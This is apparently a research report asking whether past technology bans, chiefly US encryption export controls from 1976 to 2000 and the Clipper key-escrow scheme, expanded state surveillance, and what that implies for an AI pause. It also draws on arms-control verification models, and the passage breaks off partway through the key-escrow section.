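# Did past technology prohibitions expand state surveillance, and what does that imply for an AI pause?

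## The question, and how to tell whether a ban expanded surveillance

An AI pause is an enforced halt or slowdown in developing the most capable artificial intelligence systems, by one state or by agreement among several. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for one in a 2023 open letter, and in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option. A pause would be a technology prohibition, meaning a legal ban, licence requirement or moratorium that keeps a dangerous technology, or an input to it, from some or all people. Governments have imposed many such prohibitions. The United States once treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. States also control chemicals used to make drugs, explosives and chemical weapons, and restrict who may keep dangerous germs.

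This report examines the claim that enforcing a ban on a technology requires watching everyone who might use it. On this argument, if anyone with ordinary equipment could build the banned technology, inspecting a few known suspects would miss other violators, so the state would have to watch everyone who owns the equipment. Because computers are nearly everywhere, banning certain uses of them would mean watching nearly everyone. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) predicts that a working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide, and *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of a higher risk of permanent global tyranny. Surveillance here means the systematic collection of information about people or their communications by the state, or by firms on its orders. This definition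 includes a register of customers, but a meter on a uranium enrichment line barely counts.

### Monitoring that a ban needs, and monitoring that comes along with it

Surveillance can grow during a ban for three reasons. Some of the growth is required monitoring, without which the ban would not work. For example, nobody can limit sales of a chemical without knowing who sells it. Some is opportunistic, as when officials use the ban to argue for a power they already wanted. The rest is background growth, which would have happened without the ban because telephones and databases changed or because a terrorist attack changed what voters would accept. The critics' claim is about required monitoring. Opportunistic monitoring also counts against bans if they regularly provide the excuse for it. Background growth does not count against them, but it is easy to blame on a ban because any ban that lasts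 for decades will overlap with a good deal of it.

One common form of opportunistic monitoring is function creep, the use of monitoring powers or records for purposes other than the one that justified them. The AI Now Institute gives the example of an employer that controls workers' access to company grounds with a system it later uses to track attendance. *The concept of function creep* (2021) adds that the change is hard to notice while it happens, even though it alters the system's purpose. The paper treats function creep as closely related to ratchet effects, in which a measure is easy to tighten but hard to loosen.

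Sweden shows how many ways monitoring can grow. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Swedish preventive surveillance, starts with a terrorism law from the early 1970s. It let police tap the phones of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send home. This usually affected no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, official committees refused to extend the power to anyone else. A new law extended it in 2007, and the government cited the 1970s law as proof that the change was not unprecedented.

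Naarttijärvi separates this widening of scope from two less visible processes. In a safeguard rollback, the purpose of a power stays the same but the protections around it weaken. When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to fibre-optic cables in 2008, the law barred the police from directing the collection. The police gained that right in 2013, and in 2019 the government also replaced a ban on their receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation with limits on how they could use it. The other process needs no change in the law, only technology that makes the same kind of record more revealing. A list of numbers dialled from a landline in the 1960s revealed little, while the equivalent records from a mobile phone trace its owner's movements minute by minute, yet Swedish legislators kept reusing the old privacy assessment almost word for word.

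Sweden expanded surveillance without banning a technology. If an unrelated ban had been in force during those years, observers could easily have credited it with the expansion. Checking dates and comparing countries helps avoid that mistake. A power that predates a ban, or that spread just as quickly in countries without one, is background growth. If police use a ban's records mainly for unrelated crimes, the use is opportunistic. Surveillance is required if enforcers could not find violators without it, though officials have an interest in claiming that they need everything they collect.

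### Six questions to ask of each rule

The claim becomes testable when it breaks down into things that laws, audits and court files can settle:

1. Whom did the authorities watch: firms, professionals or the public?
2. What did they record?
3. What suspicion did they need before they could look?
4. Who held the records, and who could reuse them?
5. Did the monitoring shrink when the need for it did?
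6. Did the rule achieve its aim?

"Monitoring" can mean inspecting a single chemical factory or logging every member of the public who buys its product, and arguments about a surveillance state tend to conflate the two. The first four questions together measure how intrusive a rule is: how many people are monitored, how much is recorded about them, on what suspicion, and how freely others can reuse the records.

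The last question matters because its answer affects what a case shows about the critics' argument. A lightly monitored ban that worked is evidence against the critics, while one that failed is ambiguous, because it may have failed for lack of monitoring, which would support them. A heavily monitored ban that failed anyway is the worst result for everyone, since the public lost privacy and did not get the protection.

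### Chokepoints, and the price of checking

How far enforcers must intrude depends a great deal on whether the technology has a chokepoint, a stage of production or sale with so few participants that controlling them controls the technology. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) illustrates this with two possible bans on nuclear weapons work. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, acts at a chokepoint. Inspectors would visit reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which are large, few, slow to operate and hard to disguise. A ban only on turning the material into weapons would require far more intrusion. That step is small and quick and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might need access to a great many military bases.

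*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds several proposals that copy this logic, with advanced chips in place of fissile material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise treats verified accounting of uranium and of high-end chips as comparable tasks. However, it finds no clear nuclear precedent for checking what software or hardware is doing, and it leaves open whether the amount of inspection required would be affordable.

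Chokepoints reduce the number of places to inspect. They do not remove the other difficulty, which is that an inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance usually sees other things too. Coe and Vaynman build a formal model around this. State B may secretly arm; state A may monitor B and reward it for holding back. When A relies on its own intelligence alone, a deal can hold only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W - V]$$

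The left side is what B stands to lose by cheating. *S* is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both states the cost of arming or war. The bracket beside it is the chance that cheating is discovered in a given period, either because the new arms succeed and become visible (λ) or because monitoring catches the attempt first (τ). The right side is B's temptation to cheat. It is the difference between the value of conflict to B once newly armed (*W*) and what B gets if A punishes it (*V*), weighted by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying (*k*). The factor δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the deal easier to keep, so no deal will hold below some minimum level of monitoring.

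If B opens itself to inspectors, τ rises, but past a certain level of openness A learns so much militarily useful information that it would do better to attack, or to arm in response, than to keep the bargain. That level is the ceiling on monitoring. A deal needs a level of monitoring between the minimum and the ceiling, so no deal is possible if the ceiling is below the minimum. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

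The historical cases fit reasonably well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

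This theory is about what rival governments learn about each other. The harm it counts is military disadvantage, and it leaves out citizens' privacy. But its question of how many places inspectors must enter, how often, and how closely they must look also applies to domestic bans, because on each visit inspectors learn about bystanders as well as the banned activity.

### Why some technologies need closer checks

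Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which features of a technology make that burden heavy. Nearly all technology has both legitimate and dangerous uses, so the dual-use label alone predicts little. They propose two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much an inspector would learn by accident. They coded 24 technologies, which gave 29 episodes because some changed category over time.

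| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements, with few obstacles from the technology itself | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Space systems from 1970, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

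Limits on long-range missiles were hard to verify in the mid-1960s but easier by the early 1970s. When the United States proposed a freeze in the mid-1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore demanded extensive on-site inspection, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements limiting missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe credit the divergence between the two kinds of rocket and give little credit to better satellites, whereas Coe and Vaynman use the same negotiations to show the effect of better outside monitoring. The explanations are compatible, and under either one, the need for access fell because outsiders could see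 enough without it.

By contrast, talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, partly over verification. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was a civilian craft but could not find an acceptable way to let the Soviets check. By then satellites also served navigation, reconnaissance and commercial communication, so close inspection would have exposed much more than weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that the disclosures from inspection could pose "an unacceptable risk". Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

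Nuclear power shows that arms control can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so outsiders cannot tell from a distance which it is making. But the nuclear industry is isolated from the rest of the economy and from conventional forces, so inspectors learn little beyond nuclear matters, and states that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accepted inspections.

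The scheme treats encryption, chemicals and germs differently. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in the same cell as nuclear plants, although the civilian chemical industry is everywhere, and they put biotechnology since 1953 in the worst cell. They leave out cryptography because it is neither a weapon nor a weapon platform, but they expect most of the technologies they excluded to be widespread and to have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. They also predict "insurmountable challenges" for controls on AI, since the signs of military use are hidden in source code, and they suggest governing what states do with AI instead. That forecast is about inspecting AI systems themselves, so it does not settle what inspectors would need to see if a pause limited the chips used to train them.

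The scheme as a whole also calls for some caution, because its most favourable cell contains only two of the 29 episodes, later rockets and early satellites, and the same superpower rivalry shaped both. The scheme also deliberately leaves out politics. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to the New Books Network's summary, that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can itself make an agreement possible.

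### An earlier comparison, and the limits of comparing

The closest precedent for comparing AI with encryption and biology is *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI, and because they differ from one another. He assessed whether each technology posed security or safety risks, had dual uses, had high barriers to entry for developers, and depended on physical resources that a government could control. Nuclear technology had all four traits. Encryption posed risks and had dual uses, but lacked the two traits that make control practical.

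Vermeer found that governments control physical assets much more successfully than knowledge or software. He concluded that if dangerous AI needs great resources and traceable hardware, parts of the nuclear model may suit it. If AI poses little risk, the lighter governance used for the internet may be enough. If it is both dangerous and cheap to build on general-purpose computers, controlling hardware may be impossible, and he thought aggressive restrictions could backfire as they had with encryption. He also thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. He did not rate the technologies on surveillance, so his comparison helps show whether a ban can work, but is only indirect evidence about whom the authorities would have to watch.

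He was wary of his own method, and repeated a colleague's remark that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half. The critics whom Hatz surveys object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. She answers that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they can show why an old policy would fail in a new setting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies while disclaiming any suggestion that AI firms share their motives.

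Careful reasoning cannot remove some weaknesses in the evidence. Encryption, chemicals and biology supply only a handful of distinct rules, too few for statistics. Most of the evidence is American and may not apply well to states with weaker courts or a less inquisitive press. Nobody can observe the same country in the same years without the rule, so any claim that a ban caused monitoring rests on timing and on comparison with other fields. The surviving records are also uneven. Bans that ended in lawsuits and congressional hearings left extensive records, routine licensing schemes left mostly forms, and secret programmes may have left nothing that outsiders can read. The available cases could therefore make surveillance look more extensive than it was, because scandals attract investigators, or less extensive, because some of it never came to light.

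## Export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and an eavesdropper who knows the method can try every possible number in turn. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, on a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

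| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

A thousand such computers would have cut the 56-bit search to under three years but made no practical difference to the 128-bit search. Americans could buy and use encryption of any of these strengths at home. But for most of the 1990s, firms had to limit keys to 40 bits to export mass-market software without a munitions licence.

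### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the United States put it on the Munitions List of military goods whose export the State Department controls. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, find this unsurprising for the time. (Whitfield Diffie helped to invent the public-key cryptography that secures web connections. He and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.) As banks and computer networks came to need encryption, it became a dual-use product, one with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department controlled exports of such products less strictly. But officials struggled to separate civilian encryption from military encryption, since a cipher that protects a billion-dollar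 bank transfer would protect a top-secret message just as well. They settled on strength as the test, with tighter controls on stronger encryption.

The controls served intelligence gathering. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption makes them unreadable. At the request of Congress, a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, studied the policy and interviewed senior officials. Its *Export Controls* (1996) gives two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials did not expect to prevent in the long run. The other was to monitor and influence the industry, which the government could do because firms seeking permission to export had to show it how their products worked.

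### Getting a licence

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own State Department licence. The firm had to name the product, the foreign customer and the intended use, and its contract had to bind the customer to the licence's limits on use and resale. A firm could also ask the State Department to rule that a product belonged on the Commerce Department's list. In both procedures the NSA carried out a technical review. According to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, that review determined which list applied and which munitions firms could export. The State Department then checked the result against earlier decisions and could add restrictions. It once delayed an American bank's request to use encryption at a branch in China because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm.

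Most of the detailed criteria were classified, and courts could not review a refusal under the munitions rules. Firms learned the limits by talking to the NSA before they filed an application. This explains why the National Research Council found officials and vendors in dispute. Officials said they approved nearly every application, usually within weeks. Vendors replied that they had dropped products after those early conversations, or spent months changing them, and that the approval statistics did not include any of this.

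In January 1992 the State Department proposed moving all mass-market encryption software to the Commerce list, because it thought that controlling such widely available products was impossible. The NSA appealed and won. That year the government created a narrower fast track, after negotiating with the software industry and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used one of two RSA ciphers with a 40-bit key and did not let users alter the encryption. To check a program, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a key, and the vendor had to return the correctly encrypted text.

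The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of a 40-bit key limit and suspected a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so such keys were too weak to protect business secrets. The limit let the NSA read messages it had already selected, but bulk interception depended on most people not encrypting at all. Interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, so even weak encryption would have obstructed this selection if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it.

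### Lectures, papers and patents

The munitions rules also covered "technical data", which included cryptographic algorithms. In a 1980 newsletter, the State Department told researchers that they needed approval before disclosing such data to foreign nationals, even in informal discussion. The department exempted basic theory and general mathematics. On a literal reading, a professor might have needed permission to teach applied cryptography to a class with foreign students. The National Research Council found that the government generally did not enforce the rules this way, although their vague wording could put people in legal jeopardy without their knowledge.

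The NSA had already tried to restrain academic research. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) recounts how an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers might violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. In 1978 George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor, received a secrecy order forbidding him to disclose an encryption device he had applied to patent. Inventors in Seattle received another that year for a voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders. By 1980, according to Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), the Justice Department had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

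The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, complained publicly that the government had too little power over civilian cryptography, but he had to accept a voluntary scheme. From 1980, researchers could send papers to the agency for comment before publication, and by 1982 it had received 25 papers. In 1996, the National Research Council reported that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that the scheme appeared to have had no lasting chilling effect on research.

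### Four disputes over source code

Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was harder to classify because it is both a product and a text. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export limit. He warned users not to take it abroad, but someone else posted it to an internet discussion group and copies spread worldwide. In 1993 he became the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed in January 1996 without filing charges or giving a reason. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it.

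Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same distinction. He asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included working source code, and a floppy disk containing the same code. The department allowed the book and refused the disk. Karn sued, and a district court dismissed the case in March 1996. He appealed, but the rules changed before a higher court ruled on the merits. The National Research Council saw some logic in the refusal, because typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, and because releasing the disk would have made it hard to refuse similar software. But it thought the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous" when taken to such extremes.

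Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program and discuss it at open meetings. In April 1996 a federal judge held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges sided with him in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government loosened the rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course, lost in a district court in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit court of appeals reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but returned the case to the lower court to consider the new rules. The Supreme Court never decided whether the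 controls on source code were constitutional.

### Who complied, and whether the controls worked

When large software companies complied with the export controls, they also weakened the products Americans used. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but the version anyone could download had export-strength encryption, and far more Americans used that one. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. Even the FBI told the National Research Council that the controls had quite possibly held back sales of encryption in the United States. Diffie and Landau argue that the government, unable to get a domestic restriction through Congress, came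 to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad.

The evidence on foreign products is mixed. By March 1996 a continuing survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and critics of the controls cited the count as proof that encryption was already beyond the government's control. The National Research Council looked at the brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious flaws. One British product accepted one-character keys, and an Israeli one had a master password supplied by the vendor. American products were not necessarily better. An amateur reviewer with ordinary programming tools got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours. The more important difference was that few foreign firms built encryption into general software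 such as word processors, where most customers would have used it.

The council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, though they could not affect major powers that designed their own ciphers. It also noted that most Americans did not use strong encryption even though they were free to, so some of the delay abroad was probably due to indifference.

Foreign competition then grew. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey. The count also does not show how many people used the products. There were also signs that American companies lost business.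 Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and it came to hold half of the European market.

### Export-grade keys in 2015

The controls left a weakness in the internet that long outlasted them. The 1992 fast track also limited the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key, usually to 512 bits. (Public keys need to be longer than secret keys because attackers can break them by solving a mathematical problem, which is faster than trying every value.) To comply, the designers of the web's security protocol added a weaker "export-grade" mode, which many servers still supported in 2015.

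In March 2015, researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Inria, a French research institute, announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website asked the site for a weak, export-grade key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the key although they had not requested it, and the attacker could then break it and read the traffic. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reported that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were exposed, a figure that later fell to 6.5%. LWN pointed out that the NSA's website was affected.

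*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a related attack, Logjam, which the researchers disclosed in May 2015. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. A server's signed reply did not indicate which mode it was using, so an attacker could switch the connection to export-grade keys without the browser detecting the change. Most vulnerable servers shared one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular sites.

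Both attacks also needed a mistake unrelated to export policy, a browser bug in one case and a design flaw in the other. The percentages measure exposure and do not show that criminals read anyone's traffic. Still, both attacks were possible only because the export rules had led engineers to include a deliberately weak option, and the people at risk included the Americans the policy was meant to protect.

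### The January 2000 rule and what remains

The government gave way in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered most civilian encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. For the next two years firms could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a successor to the failed Clipper chip that would let the authorities obtain keys. In September 1998 the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products more generally. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and programmers around the world were writing open-source software that no single exporter controlled. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would make similar changes by regulation, which left it free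 to change them again.

Under the rule of 14 January 2000, export restrictions largely stopped depending on key length. A firm had to submit a mass-market product for a single review and could export it if the government did not respond within 30 days. Restrictions on other products depended more on the customer, and sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence. People who published open-source code only had to notify the Commerce Department. The rule kept tighter limits on equipment for large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau identify as the main targets of American interception.

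Encryption exporters still have to file some paperwork. In June 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, ended the 30-day wait and the sales reports for less sensitive products and let exporters classify those products themselves and file an annual report instead. The annual report is a spreadsheet due each 1 February (Braverman and Wong 2024, *Reminder*). More sensitive products still require a classification request and a 30-day wait, and for some of them firms must also report sales twice a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Semi-annual sales reports*).

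### How intrusive the controls were

The authorities mostly watched firms. A maker of encryption software had to register with the State Department even if it exported nothing. The main exception was business travellers, who needed a temporary licence to carry encryption abroad for their own use. In February 1996 the government exempted them from licensing but required them to keep a record of each such trip for five years. The files on firms described products, customers and uses, and sometimes included source code, but they did not contain anyone's messages. Officials opened a file when a firm applied, without needing to suspect it of anything, whereas the investigation of Zimmermann began with a suspected offence.

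The NSA, which was also trying to read foreign communications, could learn from the products it reviewed. Learning about products was one of the original purposes of the reviews, so this was not function creep. Several firms would criticise the system to the National Research Council only in confidence, because they worried that officials would hold the criticism against their next application.

The monitoring shrank as the controls loosened, although some reporting has continued for more than 25 years after the original restrictions ended. It did not expand again after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption within weeks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls achieved their aim of holding back encryption for forty years, then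 failed in the next ten. The council's evidence supports a delay of uncertain size in the early 1990s.

The late failure of the controls partly supports critics of an AI pause. Enforcement was light because the government mostly dealt with companies that wanted to stay in business. PGP had no such company behind it at first, and anyone could copy it. To keep it from leaving the country, the government would have had to inspect what ordinary people sent over the internet, which it did not attempt. A government that bans software anyone can copy and run may therefore have to either accept leaks or monitor a great many people.

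The policy's aim was far more intrusive than its enforcement. The government kept files on a limited number of exporters so that the NSA could go on reading the communications of vastly more people abroad. That interception predated the controls, which helped to preserve it. The controls also left many Americans with weaker protection against other eavesdroppers.

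## Government access to encryption keys, 1993 to 2026

Export licensing gave American officials no direct power over the encryption that people used within the United States. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to gain some through key escrow, which keeps a copy of each encryption key where the government can obtain it with legal authority. Escrow started as an optional feature for telephones, but by 1996 companies had to promise to build it in order to get a licence to export stronger encryption software.

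The policy was prompted by a device AT&T announced in 1992, which plugged in between a phone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with a 56-bit cipher. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement that let wiretappers decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a large number, and AT&T then recalled the original models. The National Research Council also concluded that officials wanted to prevent a mass market in phones that would obstruct authorised wiretaps.

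### How the Clipper chip worked

The replacement used the Clipper chip, which the administration announced on 16 April 1993. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), officials promised that the chip gave the police "no new authorities" to listen to calls, but left open whether they would restrict other encryption by law if the voluntary approach failed. By February 1994, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard, the administration had ruled out such a law, according to NIST (1994). Nearly all the written comments on the standard had opposed it.

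Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain the system from the inside. Dorothy Denning had reviewed the classified cipher for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. Each chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit device key, *K*. During programming, a computer split the key into two components:

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Because *K*₁ was random, neither component alone revealed anything about *K*, so a thief with one component would still have had to try all 2⁸⁰ possible keys. NIST kept one set of components and the Treasury Department kept the other, both on disks in double-locked safes.

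The device key did not encrypt the calls themselves. The two phones agreed on a new session key for each call, and each chip sent an access field along with the conversation. The field contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its device key. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. To read a call, an agent with a warrant would:

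1. take the court order to the phone company, which would connect the line to a monitoring site;
2. run the encrypted call through a special computer, which used the family key to open the access fields and display the phones' serial numbers;
3. send NIST and the Treasury a certificate giving the serial number and the wiretap's legal basis and duration, which a government attorney had to confirm;
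4. wait for two officers from each agency to bring their components on disks, which the computer combined to recover the device key, then the session key, then the conversation;
5. erase the device key by the end of the authorised period and send both agencies confirmation.

The designers planned to automate these steps so that an agent could read a call within two hours of certification. As of September 1994, the agencies had not released any keys for a real investigation.

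Splitting the key between two agencies protected well against a burglar or one corrupt official, but less well against the government as a whole, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch. A device key also unlocked every call made with that chip, including any that the police had recorded before the warrant or might record after it expired. Only procedures and audits were there to prevent the police from decrypting those calls.

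In 1994 Blaze tested a related device that the NSA had lent him, and found that a user could defeat the access feature while keeping the strong encryption. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* conceded that the feature "could be nullified", but only with substantial time and trouble, and said the method was too slow for phone calls. NIST added that anyone avoiding wiretaps would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the call a second time. This was a fair reply to Blaze, but it exposed a bigger weakness in the policy, which was that a voluntary scheme could catch only criminals who chose to use it. The FBI had already seen this problem. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified FBI report from 1992 that argued for prohibiting encryption the police could not read in real time.

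### The bargain of 1996

AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, so the administration looked for a way to get software companies to build in access. In July 1996 it proposed "key recovery", in which private firms would hold the keys instead of federal agencies.

John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, recommended using export licences to promote key recovery. He sent a proposal to the president on 11 September 1996 and a tougher version, *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch 1996), to Vice President Al Gore four days later. In the first memo, he wrote that the government had no domestic controls on encryption, so "our principal lever is export controls", which could influence companies because they wanted products that worked worldwide. The Justice Department doubted that companies would keep their promises. It wanted a law that after two years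 would ban imports of encryption without key recovery, and perhaps its manufacture and sale in the United States. Deutch rejected this approach because he did not expect such a ban to pass in the United States or abroad.

Gore announced the bargain on 1 October. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put it into force on 30 December, on these terms:

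| | Terms for products without key recovery |
|---|---|
| **What a firm could export** | Products with keys of up to 56 bits, after a one-time review, except to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan |
| **What it had to promise** | A plan from senior management, with milestones, for making or selling products with key recovery and helping to build the supporting system |
| **Renewal** | Every six months, if a progress report showed that the firm was keeping to its plan |
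| **Reports on sales** | Twice a year: quantities, recipients and countries, with the name and address of the end user if available |
| **End date** | 31 December 1998, after which the firm could still support existing customers and, with a licence, sell them limited further quantities |

Products with key recovery could have keys of any length, but their encryption had to stay disabled until officials could obtain the key "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". The firms holding the keys had to release them within two hours of a lawful request and keep the request confidential. They also had to give the government the name, birth date and social security number of every employee who handled keys. Each needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check.

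Gore promised in the *Statement of the Vice President* (1996; Bureau of Industry and Security copy) that key recovery would be voluntary within the United States and that Americans could keep using any encryption they liked. But if key recovery had caught on in exports, many Americans would probably have ended up with it too, as they had with 40-bit software.

Key recovery did not catch on. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance in October 1996 to develop it, and more than fifty eventually joined. Their commitment is doubtful. RSA was a founding member, but in September 1997 its president, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. On 31 December 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration abolished the key recovery plans and the six-monthly reviews.

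### Why key escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people about the policy and interviewed 11, including former officials, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners. They conclude that the decisive cause was industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products the American government could read. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". The Commerce Department's former head of export administration also thought the scheme could not work if companies did not want it to.

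The other explanations fit less well. The policy survived for several years after Blaze's discovery in 1994. In 1997 a group of prominent cryptographers warned that key recovery would be costly and insecure on a large scale, and one campaigner recalled that officials could no longer just ask to be trusted. Jarvis and Martin think such criticism had a minor effect at most, because officials could accept some insecurity in exchange for access. The lawsuits over source code were unfinished, and McConnell said that policy papers for the president never mentioned them as relevant. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He credited the court rulings and public anger over privacy, and saw little influence from industry.

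Foreign refusal is hard to separate from the industry explanation, because companies mainly argued that foreign customers would refuse products with key escrow. In May 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it that October. Those decisions made the companies' warning credible. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, complained that nobody had examined the warning closely. He thought a foreign government might have accepted a product if its own courts controlled the keys.

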